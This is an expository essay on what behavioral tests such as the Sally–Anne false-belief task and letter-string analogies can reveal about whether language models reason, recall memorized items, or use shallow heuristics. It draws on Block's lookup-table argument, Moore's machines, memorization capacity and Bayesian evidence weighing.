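# What behavioral tests can reveal about how language models reach their answers

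## Three ways to pass the same test

Behavioral testing of language models means giving a model questions or tasks and drawing conclusions from its answers, without examining the computations that produced them. Many of the tests come from experimental psychology. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) give several reasons for borrowing them: companies often keep the internals of their strongest models private, behavior is what users encounter, and a large model's behavior is often too complex to predict from what anyone understands of its internal numbers. Besides a score, they want the tests to provide information about the mechanism, meaning the procedure and representations a model uses to turn an input into an answer, because the mechanism determines what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried yet.

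Very different mechanisms can produce the same correct answer on a test such as the false-belief task. This is a standard test of whether a child understands that other people can be wrong about the world. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) describes a version given to children in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move.

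A language model given this story in writing might answer "the basket" because it has kept track of what Sally saw. It might instead be reproducing the answer from a copy of the story in its training data. Or it might follow a rule such as "name the place where the object was first", which takes no account of Sally.

As controls, Baron-Cohen and colleagues asked each child where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning. Every child answered both questions correctly, so the 16 of 20 autistic children who failed the belief question had not lost track of the marble. On a second trial the marble went into the experimenter's pocket, and the children who failed pointed to the pocket, which ruled out a habit of pointing to one fixed place. These controls explain failures much better than passes. In the standard story, "Where was the marble in the beginning?" has the same right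 answer as the question about Sally, so anyone who confused the two questions would still answer both correctly.

### How the tests get into the training text

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple numerical units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes its training in two stages. In pretraining, the network reads text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words in total. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction errors. In posttraining, developers train the network further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing a text. Reasoning models also learn to write out intermediate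 steps before they answer. All of these models produce text by predicting a token, adding it to the text so far, and repeating.

A collection of text that large includes psychology's own literature. The Sally–Anne story has been in print for four decades, usually alongside the right answer and an explanation. When test items or their answers appear in the training data, researchers call it contamination. A test item that appeared in the training data and that the model answers by recall is a memorized stimulus.

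A model trained to predict text may be able to do more than repeat text. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating a system's training objective as a full description of what the system does. For example, a network could better predict the end of an unfamiliar story about a moved object if it tracked who saw what. Determining whether a given network has learned to do this requires empirical evidence beyond how engineers trained it.

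### A second example: letter strings

If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to? Hofstadter's *The Copycat Project* (1984) proposed puzzles like this as a miniature world for studying how people make analogies. Most people answer *ijl*. Mitchell's *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001) lists rules that give other answers. "Replace the rightmost letter by a d" gives *ijd*. "Replace every c by a d" leaves *ijk* unchanged, since it has no c. "Replace any string by *abd*" gives *abd*.

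All these rules fit the example, but they give different answers for *ijk*. Solvers can still reach *ijl* in different ways, so Mitchell uses the string *iijjkk* to distinguish them. A solver who replaces the rightmost letter with its successor in the alphabet gets *iijjkl*. Most people answer *iijjll*, because they treat each pair of letters as the counterpart of a single letter in *abc*.

The Sally–Anne story determines whether Sally believes the object is in the basket or the box, but nothing comparable makes *ijl* the correct answer to a letter-string problem. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) counts *pqrt* as the correct change to *pqrs* because people tend to prefer it, while acknowledging that *pqrd* follows from a literal rule. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with university students on letter strings in *Emergent Analogical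 Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this comparison relied on the researchers' own intuitions about which answers showed abstract reasoning. An answer marked wrong may therefore come from a consistent procedure that the experimenters did not have in mind.

These puzzles are very probably in the training text too. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, quote Webb's team as conceding during peer review that GPT-3 might have been trained on other letter-string problems, since a number of web pages discuss them. Hodel and West then asked ChatGPT for examples of such problems and got some. They call this evidence circumstantial because ChatGPT was trained on more data than GPT-3. It is also more about the format than about any particular item, since a model can learn what a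 letter-string puzzle looks like without having seen the one on the test.

### What each mechanism predicts

The three mechanisms give the same answer on a familiar item, so it is more useful to define them by how they behave on other items. General reasoning is a procedure that follows the structure of a problem, so it also works on unfamiliar instances. Recall works on memorized items and close copies of them, but provides no answer to other items. A shallow heuristic is a rule based on surface features, which gives right answers on common items and wrong ones where those features mislead.

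Two kinds of new test items can help tell the mechanisms apart. A novel item is written so that neither it nor a close variant is likely to have been in the training data. An altered item is a known one with a small change that makes a different answer correct, though the item still looks familiar. For instance, Sally might stay in the doorway and watch Anne move the marble. In its pure form, each mechanism should produce the following results on these items.

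| Item | General reasoning | Recall | "Name the first location" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published story, word for word | Right | Right | Right |
| A novel story in which the person misses the move | Right | No stored answer | Right |
| The published story, altered so that Sally watches the move | Right: the box | Wrong: the basket | Wrong: the basket |
| A novel story in which the person watches the move | Right | No stored answer | Wrong |

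The published story doesn't distinguish the mechanisms. A model that relies on recall or on the first-location rule will fail the altered story, but both mechanisms give the same wrong answer, so the failure doesn't show which one the model used. On a novel story with the old structure, a model relying on recall fails and one using the rule passes. An experimenter who wants to know why a model passes therefore needs to combine several kinds of item and look at which wrong answers the model gives as well as how many.

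A system can pass an entire test using shallow heuristics. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) describes an example from RAVEN, a collection of 70,000 picture puzzles in which the solver completes a grid of figures by choosing among eight candidates. Each wrong candidate was made by changing one attribute of the right one, such as its shape or size, so the right answer is the one with the most common value of each attribute. Other researchers trained a neural network on the eight candidates without showing it the grid, and it reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

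### Regions on a scale

The three mechanisms blend into one another along a scale. Suppose a model follows the rule "name the place where the person last saw the object". This rule works when Sally leaves and when she watches from the doorway, but it fails if Anne telephones Sally to say the marble is now in the box. One could add a clause for Sally being told, then another for Sally not trusting Anne. After enough clauses, it would be odd to still call the rule shallow. Rules for letter strings vary in the same gradual way. "Replace the last letter by d" fails at *ijk*, and "advance the last letter" fails at *iijjkk*. "Advance the last group" succeeds there but gives *kjj* for *kji*, where most people see a sequence running backward and answer *lji*.

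Recall also comes in degrees. A model may reproduce a story verbatim, match it to a stored story with different names, or blend the answers to several similar stories. Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* calls this blending "approximate retrieval", a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. Skeptics about language models mostly argue that models do something like this. According to Millière and Buckner, more sophisticated skeptics accept that models handle cases close to their training examples but deny that they reliably handle cases far from them. Whether a case counts as close depends on the measure of similarity, and there is no agreed measure for stories about marbles.

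A single model may also use more than one mechanism, just as most adults remember 7 × 8 but have to work out 47 × 86. A model could recall the Sally–Anne story, apply a rule of thumb to stories that resemble it, and track the characters' beliefs when it writes out its steps. Asking which mechanism a model uses therefore makes sense only for a stated range of items and conditions.

General reasoning also doesn't have to work the way human reasoning does. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) attribute much of the dispute over whether models have a theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe and want) to researchers meaning different things by the term. Some mean that a model's answers match people's, while others mean that its computations do. Some in the second group mean more specifically that the model has a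 theory of how beliefs drive actions and works backward from actions to beliefs. Researchers still disagree about whether people do this themselves. Rival accounts hold that people simulate the other person's decision, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. A model that accurately tracked beliefs across many unfamiliar stories would count as a general reasoner even if its method were unlike any of these.

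An example from the same authors shows why a test can work for one population and fail for another. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and watches whether it reaches for its own forehead when it sees its reflection. An engineer could build a robot that passes by programming it to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. This would not show that the robot recognizes itself, or that the test never measured self-recognition in anyone. The test is informative about children to the extent that they don't have that instruction built in. A language model has been trained on text that describes the test, so we need to check whether it learned the passing response from that text.

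### Computing the same thing, and computing it the same way

The vision researcher David Marr, in *Vision* (1982), distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device, and used a supermarket cash register to explain them. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds, because addition fits our notions of a fair bill. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, for example Arabic numerals and the schoolroom method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical machinery. The levels are only loosely related, and several algorithms can carry out the same computation. What this report calls a mechanism belongs to the middle level.

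The philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if their intermediate steps also correspond. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, specifies that each intermediate state of one procedure must have exactly one counterpart in the other, and that whenever the first procedure moves from one state to the next, the second must move between the counterparts.

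Buller takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One hypothesis is that for any input *n* it computes

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*.

For the inputs 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the output is *n*. For 6, the product is 120, and adding 6 gives 126. The rival hypothesis is that the computer ends by adding (2*n* − *n*) instead of *n*. The two formulas give the same output for every number, so they are weakly equivalent. They are not strongly equivalent, because a machine running the second takes steps that a machine running the first does not.

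The example contains two kinds of underdetermination, where the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. After five inputs, an observer could reasonably think that the machine just returns whatever it receives, until the sixth input rules this out. But no further input can show whether the machine adds *n* or (2*n* − *n*), because both procedures always give the same output. Buller concludes that input–output behavior cannot decide between weakly equivalent procedures, and that any evidence for one over the other has to concern the steps between input and output.

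A model's success on the Sally–Anne story does not show how it reached the answer. People arguing about language models often go from this practical problem with one story to a problem of principle, and claim that no behavioral test could ever show whether a model was recalling, following a shallow rule or reasoning. The argument from weak equivalence does not support this much stronger claim, because recall, the first-location rule and general reasoning give different answers to some inputs and so are not weakly equivalent. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He credited mainly behavioral experiments on human vision with showing that the brain does not use the first algorithm he and Tomaso Poggio had proposed for matching the images of the two eyes.

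Still, it is only somewhat reassuring that a better test exists in principle. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued in 2001 that practical underdetermination can undermine a theory as thoroughly as underdetermination in principle if it keeps recurring, because there may always be alternatives that nobody has thought of yet and that the existing evidence supports equally well. Testers of language models face this problem, because an altered story rules out the shallow rules its designer thought of, but the model may be using another rule.

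The problem of principle does apply to the question of whether a model that reasons generally does so the way people do, or by one general procedure rather than another. But much depends on what counts as output. Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people up to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been among them. Someone who stops on finding the digit will give the same answers as someone who always searches the whole list. But response times grew with the length of the list and did not depend on the digit's position, which suggested that people searched the whole list. A model's output also includes more than its final answer, since the model assigns probabilities to answers it did not give and may write out its steps. Two procedures that agree on every final answer can still differ in those probabilities or steps.

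No such test could distinguish a perfect reasoner from a machine that looked up the right response to every possible conversation in a table. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981 as an objection to judging intelligence by conversation. Millière and Buckner reply that language models are not literally such machines, because they can memorize only a limited amount and they produce text that was not in their training data. This is a good reply, but the evidence for it comes from measuring how much a network can store and comparing its output with its training text, and a perfect score on the false-belief task would not have established either point.

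## What a finite set of answers can settle in principle

The mathematician Edward Moore asked in 1956 how much an experimenter can learn about a machine in a sealed box by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. The machines in his paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, have a finite number of internal states. Each state shows a fixed output, and the present state and the input together determine the next state. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment would tell the two apart. This holds even if the experimenter has many identical copies of the box and tries something different on each.

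A box with one button and one light shows why. The light starts off, and every press switches it. The simplest machine that does this has two states, and each press moves it from one to the other. An experimenter who presses the button five times sees off, on, off, on, off, on. A machine with six states in a row could produce the same sequence, with each press moving it one state along until the last state, where the button does nothing. On the sixth press, the two-state machine's light goes off and the six-state machine's light stays on. A sixth press would therefore distinguish these two machines, but it would not rule out a seven-state machine that gets stuck one press later.

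The same construction works for any machine. One can build a copy that also counts its inputs and behaves differently from the original once the count exceeds the length of the longest run in the experiment.

For each of Moore's rivals, some input would reveal a difference, whereas no input could separate the formulas ending in *n* and (2*n* − *n*). But another rival always remains, so no finite set of stories about Sally and Anne can prove, from the answers alone, that a model will track beliefs correctly in the next one. This limit is little cause for alarm, because it also applies to a pocket calculator. Moore's rivals also need one more state to go undetected for one more press of the button.

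### Block's table of conversations

The machine that Ned Block described in 1981 has an answer ready for everything. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used it against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The argument has five premises:

1. In an hour, people can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
2. Some of these strings are conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. A large enough team could in principle write them all down.
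3. A simple machine can use the list. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.
4. For an hour, this machine can reply sensibly to anything at all, so it has the capacity in question.
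5. The machine is not intelligent. Every clever reply is one that a programmer thought of beforehand.

Block concludes that the capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its behavior also matters. He does not require the system to work as people do. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, he says, we should call them intelligent even if psychologists found that they processed information quite differently from us.

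Block uses an example to argue that the fifth premise doesn't give "intelligent" a new meaning. A man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's chess is brilliant, but nobody who knows his method would take it as evidence that he is intelligent.

The fourth premise matters more for anyone testing a language model. Whatever one calls the table, it gives a sensible speaker's answers on every test of up to an hour, so no such test can reveal that it is a table. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) applies this point to AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and argues that even better benchmarks of the same kind could not distinguish a system that reasons from one that looks up its answers. This follows for language models only if a model could contain the table, which Block did not try to show.

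### Two representations with the same behavior

A related argument came out of a 1970s dispute among psychologists over whether mental images are much like pictures or are sets of propositions, meaning abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioral data could not decide between the two views, because a representation yields no predictions until someone specifies the processes that operate on it.

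His proof uses three kinds of process. Encoding, *E*, turns a stimulus *S* into an internal representation. Transformation, *T*, turns one representation into another. Decoding, *D*, turns a representation into a response. A picture theory with these processes predicts the response *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))). Suppose that a function *f* translates every picture into its own set of propositions, and that its inverse *f*⁻¹ translates back. A propositional theory can then use these processes:

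*E*\*(*S*) = *f*(*E*(*S*))

*T*\*(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*x*)))

*D*\*(*x*) = *D*(*f*⁻¹(*x*))

When the operations run in order, each *f*⁻¹ undoes the *f* before it, leaving *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))), the response that the picture theory predicted. The timing can also match if the propositional theory's operations are fast enough to make up for the time spent translating. Anderson thought nobody knew enough physiology to rule that out.

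Anderson's example is an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. The further the letter is from upright, the longer they take, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. Anderson's picture model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates the grid in small steps. His propositional model stores a list of line segments, with their lengths and angles, and changes the letter's angle of orientation in equally small steps. Both models predict the same delays. Anderson says that changing the angle slowly, when it could be changed all at once, is no more arbitrary than rotating a grid slowly.

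In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem did not support these conclusions and charged Anderson with five fallacies. One was assuming that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. Another was holding that propositional models deserve equal credit once they can account for the data behind the image models. Anderson had already conceded part of this. He allowed that parsimony and efficiency might show whether people use one code or two, and he pointed out that a theory with mimics is still testable, since evidence against it also counts against all its mimics.

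The dispute over the invertible function matters for shallow heuristics because Anderson's proof requires the mimicking theory to keep every distinction that the original theory makes. A system that names the object's first location need not record whether Sally watched the move. If it doesn't, two stories that differ only in this respect get the same internal representation, and no *f*⁻¹ can recover the difference. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the first-location rule could mimic a system that tracks beliefs. It does apply to two systems that both track who saw what, one in a diagram and the other in sentences. Researchers have since found neural networks that compute the same function in different ways.

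A word-for-word copy of the story also keeps every distinction. A machine that stores such copies and looks up a response to each satisfies Anderson's condition, and this is Block's machine again. Neither argument limits how much a system can store or how fast it can work. Real networks have such limits, and Millière and Buckner note that complexity theory can prove bounds on what the transformer, the design behind most language models, can compute under various constraints.

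### When the number of states has a limit

Suppose the experimenter knows that the box with the button has at most five states. Five presses produce a sequence of six states, counting the starting one, so at least one state must appear twice. Once a state repeats, the machine can only go around the same loop. The light alternated the whole time, so the loop has an even number of steps and the light will alternate forever. The experimenter can therefore stop after five presses and be certain about every later one. A machine that alternated for five presses and then broke the pattern would need at least six states.

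The engineer Tsun Chow worked out a general version in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978). Suppose a design has *n* states, and the program meant to follow it is known to have at most *m*. Each of Chow's test sequences starts from a reset, brings the program to one of the design's states, and tries one of the possible inputs there. It then adds up to *m* − *n* further inputs to reach any extra states the program may have. It ends with inputs that produce different outputs from the design's different states, to check that the program is in the right one. If the program gives the right outputs on all these sequences, it will follow the design on input sequences of any length.

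To reach this certainty with *k* different inputs, the method can need as many as *n*² × *k*^(*m* − *n* + 1) sequences. For a design with two states and ten buttons, and a program with up to six extra states, that is 40 million. Each additional state the program might have multiplies the number by ten. The number grows this quickly because extra states can work like a combination lock. The program behaves normally until someone presses one particular series of buttons, and an experimenter can be sure of finding that series only by trying every possible series.

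Nobody could test a language model this way, because it has too many states. Its inputs are tokens, and there may be 100,000 different ones. If we treat the model as one of Moore's machines, its state is its current input text, so a model that reads up to 100,000 tokens has up to 10^500,000 states. The logic is still useful, because a fact about the size of the machine can exclude whole classes of rivals that no amount of questioning could exclude by itself. That fact has to come from outside the behavior, since we can't tell from a model's answers how many parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) it has.

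### How long a table could keep talking

Block considered the objection that his machine would be too big. He supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He added that the tapes might even fit inside a human head if matter somewhere turned out to be infinitely divisible.

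The reply works for Block's purpose. Someone who wants to know how an existing system gets its answers has a different purpose, though, and for that person the size of the table matters a great deal. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could keep up if it had to obey the laws of physics. (The Turing test is the conversation test Block had in mind, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.)

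Shieber assumes that English carries about one bit of information per letter, five letters to a word, at 200 words a minute. That makes 5 × 200 ÷ 60, or about 16.7 bits a second, so the number of different conversations lasting *t* seconds is about 2^(16.7*t*). If the table needs at least one bit of storage for each, then

*t* = log₂(bits of storage) ÷ 16.7.

For storage, Shieber imagines a sphere 13.8 billion light-years across that holds one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ meters on a side. This comes to roughly 2⁶¹⁰ bits, which he calls a gross overestimate. Dividing 610 by 16.7 gives a limit of 36.6 seconds, and making the sphere ten times wider adds 0.6 seconds. Most of this storage would be useless, because a signal from it could not reach the judge before the test ended. When Shieber excludes everything too far away, the limit falls to about 27 seconds and no longer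 depends on the size of the universe.

| Storage | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole sphere, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Only what light can reach during the test | about 27 seconds |
| A machine the size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25 seconds |
| A machine a mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

The inputs are rough, but errors in them have a limited effect because the time grows only with the logarithm of the storage. Block had suggested several ways to shrink his machine. It could store a branching tree with one prepared reply to each remark, so that only the judge's remarks multiply the possibilities, but this at best doubles the time. A judge who kept to the 850 words of Basic English would extend it somewhat further, but neither change brings it close to an hour.

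Block's last suggestion was a hybrid, with a fairly small number of trees and a bag of tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", the program might print "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out the hybrid, since a trick that works on any sentence containing "father" takes up hardly any space.

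Shieber also responds to the general form of the critics' argument, that intelligence logically requires something more than the behavior in the test. He accepts that passing does not logically entail this extra something, but argues that the test can still reveal it. For pure tables, the numbers support his claim.

### What fits in a trillion parameters

Millière and Buckner's reply to Block relied on the fact that language models can memorize only a limited amount. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by training small models, the largest with about 20 million parameters, on random sequences. No rule can predict a random sequence, so the models could reproduce only what they had memorized. They stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

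If the rate of about 3.6 bits per parameter holds for much larger models, a model with a trillion parameters can store about 3.6 × 10¹² bits. By Shieber's formula, that is enough for two and a half seconds of conversation, or about eight words.

Letter-string puzzles give a similar result. Some experimenters shuffle the alphabet, print the new order in the question and ask for answers that follow it. Twenty-six letters have 26 × 25 × … × 1 orderings, about 4 × 10²⁶. Even if a model stored one bit per ordering, far too little to hold an answer, it could cover only about one ordering in 10¹⁴. A complete table would take more than 10²⁶ parameters. The exact storage rate hardly matters, because if a model could use all 16 bits in which developers commonly store a parameter, its capacity would rise less than fivefold.

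This calculation applies to answers that the model stores as separate facts. Morris and colleagues used random sequences because these have no shorter description. In contrast, a short program can generate all the correct answers to letter-string puzzles, so a model might give 4 × 10²⁶ right answers with very little storage. It would then be using a rule, and we would still have to ask which one.

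### Drawing the items at random

An experimenter can't ask 4 × 10²⁶ questions, but random sampling makes that unnecessary. Suppose a model's table covers a share *c* of possible items and the model fails on the rest. The model will answer *N* randomly drawn items all correctly with probability *c*^*N*. With 90% coverage and 50 items, that probability is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

| Share of items in the table | Chance of passing 50 random items | Random items needed to push the chance below 5% |
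|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 99% | 61% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

Fifty items would reveal little about a lookup table that stored answers to 99% of the possible items. But when the items use shuffled alphabets, a trillion-parameter model could not store answers to anywhere near 1% of them, so a table has practically no chance of passing more than a few except by guessing.

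Guessing matters more in false-belief stories, where the only plausible answers may be the basket and the box. A model that has 90% of the stories in its table and flips a coin for the rest will be right 95% of the time, which raises its chance of getting all 50 stories right from 0.5% to nearly 8%. Experimenters also seldom require a perfect score, and a table with 90% coverage would be expected to get 45 out of 50 right even without guessing.

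The 0.5% is the chance that such a table would pass. The chance that a passing model is such a table also depends on how plausible the table was beforehand and how well other explanations predict the result.

The calculation also assumes that the experimenter's choice of items is independent of what is in the table. Published items break this assumption, because the experimenter's questions and the model's answers come from the same text. If a thousand false-belief stories of 200 words each are in print, then at Shieber's five bits a word, a trillion-parameter model could store them all verbatim in a million bits, using fewer than 300,000 of its parameters. The table could then cover every published item, so the probability that it contains all fifty items in a test drawn from them would be 100%.

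Compact heuristics can survive for a different reason, which is that the test may include no case where they fail. Suppose every puzzle with a shuffled alphabet asks for the same change as *abc* to *abd*. The rule "replace the last letter with the one printed after it" then gives the right answer for every ordering, so the experimenter could draw a million orderings without catching it. Catching it requires a wider family of puzzles, such as one that includes doubled letters like *iijjkk*. Likewise, the stories can't expose the first-location rule unless some of the people in them stay and watch. If half of them do, the rule is right half the time and has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of answering all 50 stories correctly.

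Konigsberg is right that a lookup table and a reasoner could agree on every answer. But if the model's size is known and the items are drawn at random from a large enough space, a table of separate answers is no longer a plausible explanation of the model's performance. A rule that works across the whole space is still plausible, but random sampling from that space can't show whether the rule fails on items outside it.

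### Counting combinations of skills

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used a similar counting argument in *Skill-Mix*, with short texts instead of puzzles. They listed about a hundred language skills, such as using a metaphor or a particular form of logical argument, and about a hundred topics. They then picked *k* skills and one topic at random and asked a model for a short text on the topic that showed all the skills. GPT-4, then the strongest public model, did reasonably well with *k* = 5. They argued from probability calculations that it was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training.

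The simplest version of the argument, that there are more combinations than training examples, is doubtful for five skills. There are about 75 million ways to choose five skills out of a hundred, and a hundred topics bring the total to 7.5 billion combinations. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, but a collection of 10 trillion tokens would contain 200 billion passages of 50 tokens. The combinations outnumber the passages only at seven skills, where there are about 1.6 trillion combinations.

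A better version relies on most combinations being rare. Suppose that each skill appears in one passage in 100, independently of the others, and each topic in one passage in 10,000. Five given skills then occur together in one passage in 10¹⁰, so the collection would contain about 20 such passages across all topics and 0.002 on the required topic. Almost every combination would be new to the model. But if each skill appears in one passage in 20, the expected number rises from 0.002 to about 6, so a typical combination would already be in the data. The expected number depends on the fifth power of the skill frequency, so a fivefold error in that frequency changes the result by a factor of about 3,000. Skills also don't occur independently, since someone who writes with one rhetorical device probably uses others.

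Even if every combination of skills were new, that would show only that the model hadn't copied a finished passage. A system could still store one or two stock patterns for each skill and try to fit five of them together. It would need only a few hundred patterns, however many combinations there are. The texts have to be short and make sense as a whole, which makes crudely joined patterns less likely to pass. But the graders were also language models, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and a grader that looks for the surface signs of a metaphor will give credit for a stock one. Skills that interfere with each other would be a harder test. For instance, an ironic sentence means the opposite of what it says, so a writer who uses one as the premise of a logical argument has to work out which meaning the conclusion follows from.

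## Weighing rival explanations by how well they predict behavior

Bayes' rule gets from the chance that a lookup table would pass a test to the chance that a model which passed is a lookup table. For a result *R* and a list of mechanisms that might have produced it, the probability of mechanism *M* after the result is

Pr(*M* | *R*) = Pr(*M*) × Pr(*R* | *M*) ÷ Pr(*R*).

The prior, Pr(*M*), is how plausible the mechanism was before the test. The likelihood, Pr(*R* | *M*), is how probable the result would be if the model used that mechanism. Pr(*R*) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the mechanisms on the list. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

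Suppose an experimenter gives a model the standard Sally–Anne story, then the altered one in which Sally watches the move. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern each mechanism predicts, with some allowance for errors and lucky guesses.

| | General reasoning | Memorization | Shallow heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chance of passing the standard story | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
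| **Probability after a pass** | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Chance of passing the altered story | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| **Probability after a further pass** | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| **Probability after a failure instead** | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

For the standard story, prior times likelihood is 0.285 for reasoning, 0.285 for memorization and 0.36 for the heuristic. These sum to 0.93, so after a pass the probability of reasoning is 0.285 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.31, which is close to its prior. The altered story changes that probability much more, whether the model passes or fails, because the three explanations predict different results for it.

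A Bayes factor measures how strongly a result supports a hypothesis, separately from the prior. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the result if the hypothesis is false. The pass on the standard story has a Bayes factor of 1.03 for reasoning against the other two mechanisms combined, and the pass on the altered story has a Bayes factor of 6.6.

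The calculation changes if the test makes an auxiliary demand, meaning it requires something besides the ability it should measure. Suppose the altered story is so long that even a model that reasons passes only half the time, while the other two chances stay the same. Both results are then weaker evidence, because a failure leaves the probability of reasoning at 0.20 instead of 0.07, and a pass leaves it at 0.63 instead of 0.75.

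### How well anyone knows the numbers

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses this framework to argue that behavior is weaker evidence about language models than about people. Decades of psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology have narrowed down the strategies that people could plausibly be using. Researchers also understand many of the auxiliary factors in human testing, such as attention, motivation and working memory. For language models, the priors are weak, and researchers know much less about how prompt formatting, the division of text into tokens, and training data affect behavior. The abstract concludes that behavioral evidence about models is "systematically underdetermining", and that examining their internals can distinguish between hypotheses when behavior can't.

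The speaker was probably Raphaël Millière. The program of ICML's *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2026), a workshop held on July 11, lists him as an invited speaker. A seminar announcement by Hughes (2026), in *MQ Philosophy WIP*, gives his abstract for a very similar talk the following month about his joint work with Jennifer Hu.

Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, also start from a Bayesian framework. Theirs makes no assumption about the kind of system under study. They conclude in favor of behavioral testing and, like Hagendorff and colleagues, point to the size of language models and the secrecy of the companies that train them. They borrow the biologists' word "umwelt", the world as a particular organism perceives it, for the way a model takes in its surroundings. An experimenter who knows a model's umwelt can set better priors and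 avoid tasks that make no sense for that model.

Both sides accept Bayes' rule but disagree about how well anyone can estimate the probabilities it requires. Weak priors are the smaller problem. Suppose a skeptic gives reasoning a prior of 0.05 and an optimist gives it 0.7, and both divide the rest between memorization and the heuristic in the same proportion as before. After the two passes in the table, their probabilities for reasoning rise to 0.27 and 0.94. If the model passes two more altered items, and the results are independent of one another given the mechanism, the skeptic's probability rises to 0.93 and the optimist's to above 0.99.

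Poorly known likelihoods cause larger errors. If the heuristic would pass the altered story 80% of the time instead of 15%, the probability of reasoning after a pass is 0.43 instead of 0.75. Testing more items won't necessarily help, because their results may not be independent. Suppose the 15% means that 15 in every 100 plausible heuristics pass every altered story of this kind and the rest fail them all. The probability of reasoning after ten passes is then only 0.51, but an experimenter who wrongly treated the ten results as independent would put it at almost 1.

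Uncertainty about auxiliary factors is easier to reduce. The standard approach is to average over the possibilities, which statisticians call marginalizing. If a reasoner would pass 85% of the time in half of all prompt formats and 15% of the time in the other half, someone who doesn't know which kind a test uses has to assume a 50% pass rate, the figure that made a failure so uninformative above. But the experimenter can present the same story in twenty formats and measure how much the format matters. A child would remember the story, but each session with a model can start afresh. The talk's argument is therefore strongest for shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because their likelihoods can't be estimated, and weaker for formatting.

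Evidence from inside a model also has to be weighed by how likely it is under each explanation, since a network might encode what Sally believes without using it. Little such evidence exists so far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that claims about machine cognition rest mainly on behavioral evidence, and that internal evidence is mostly absent for models that act as agents.

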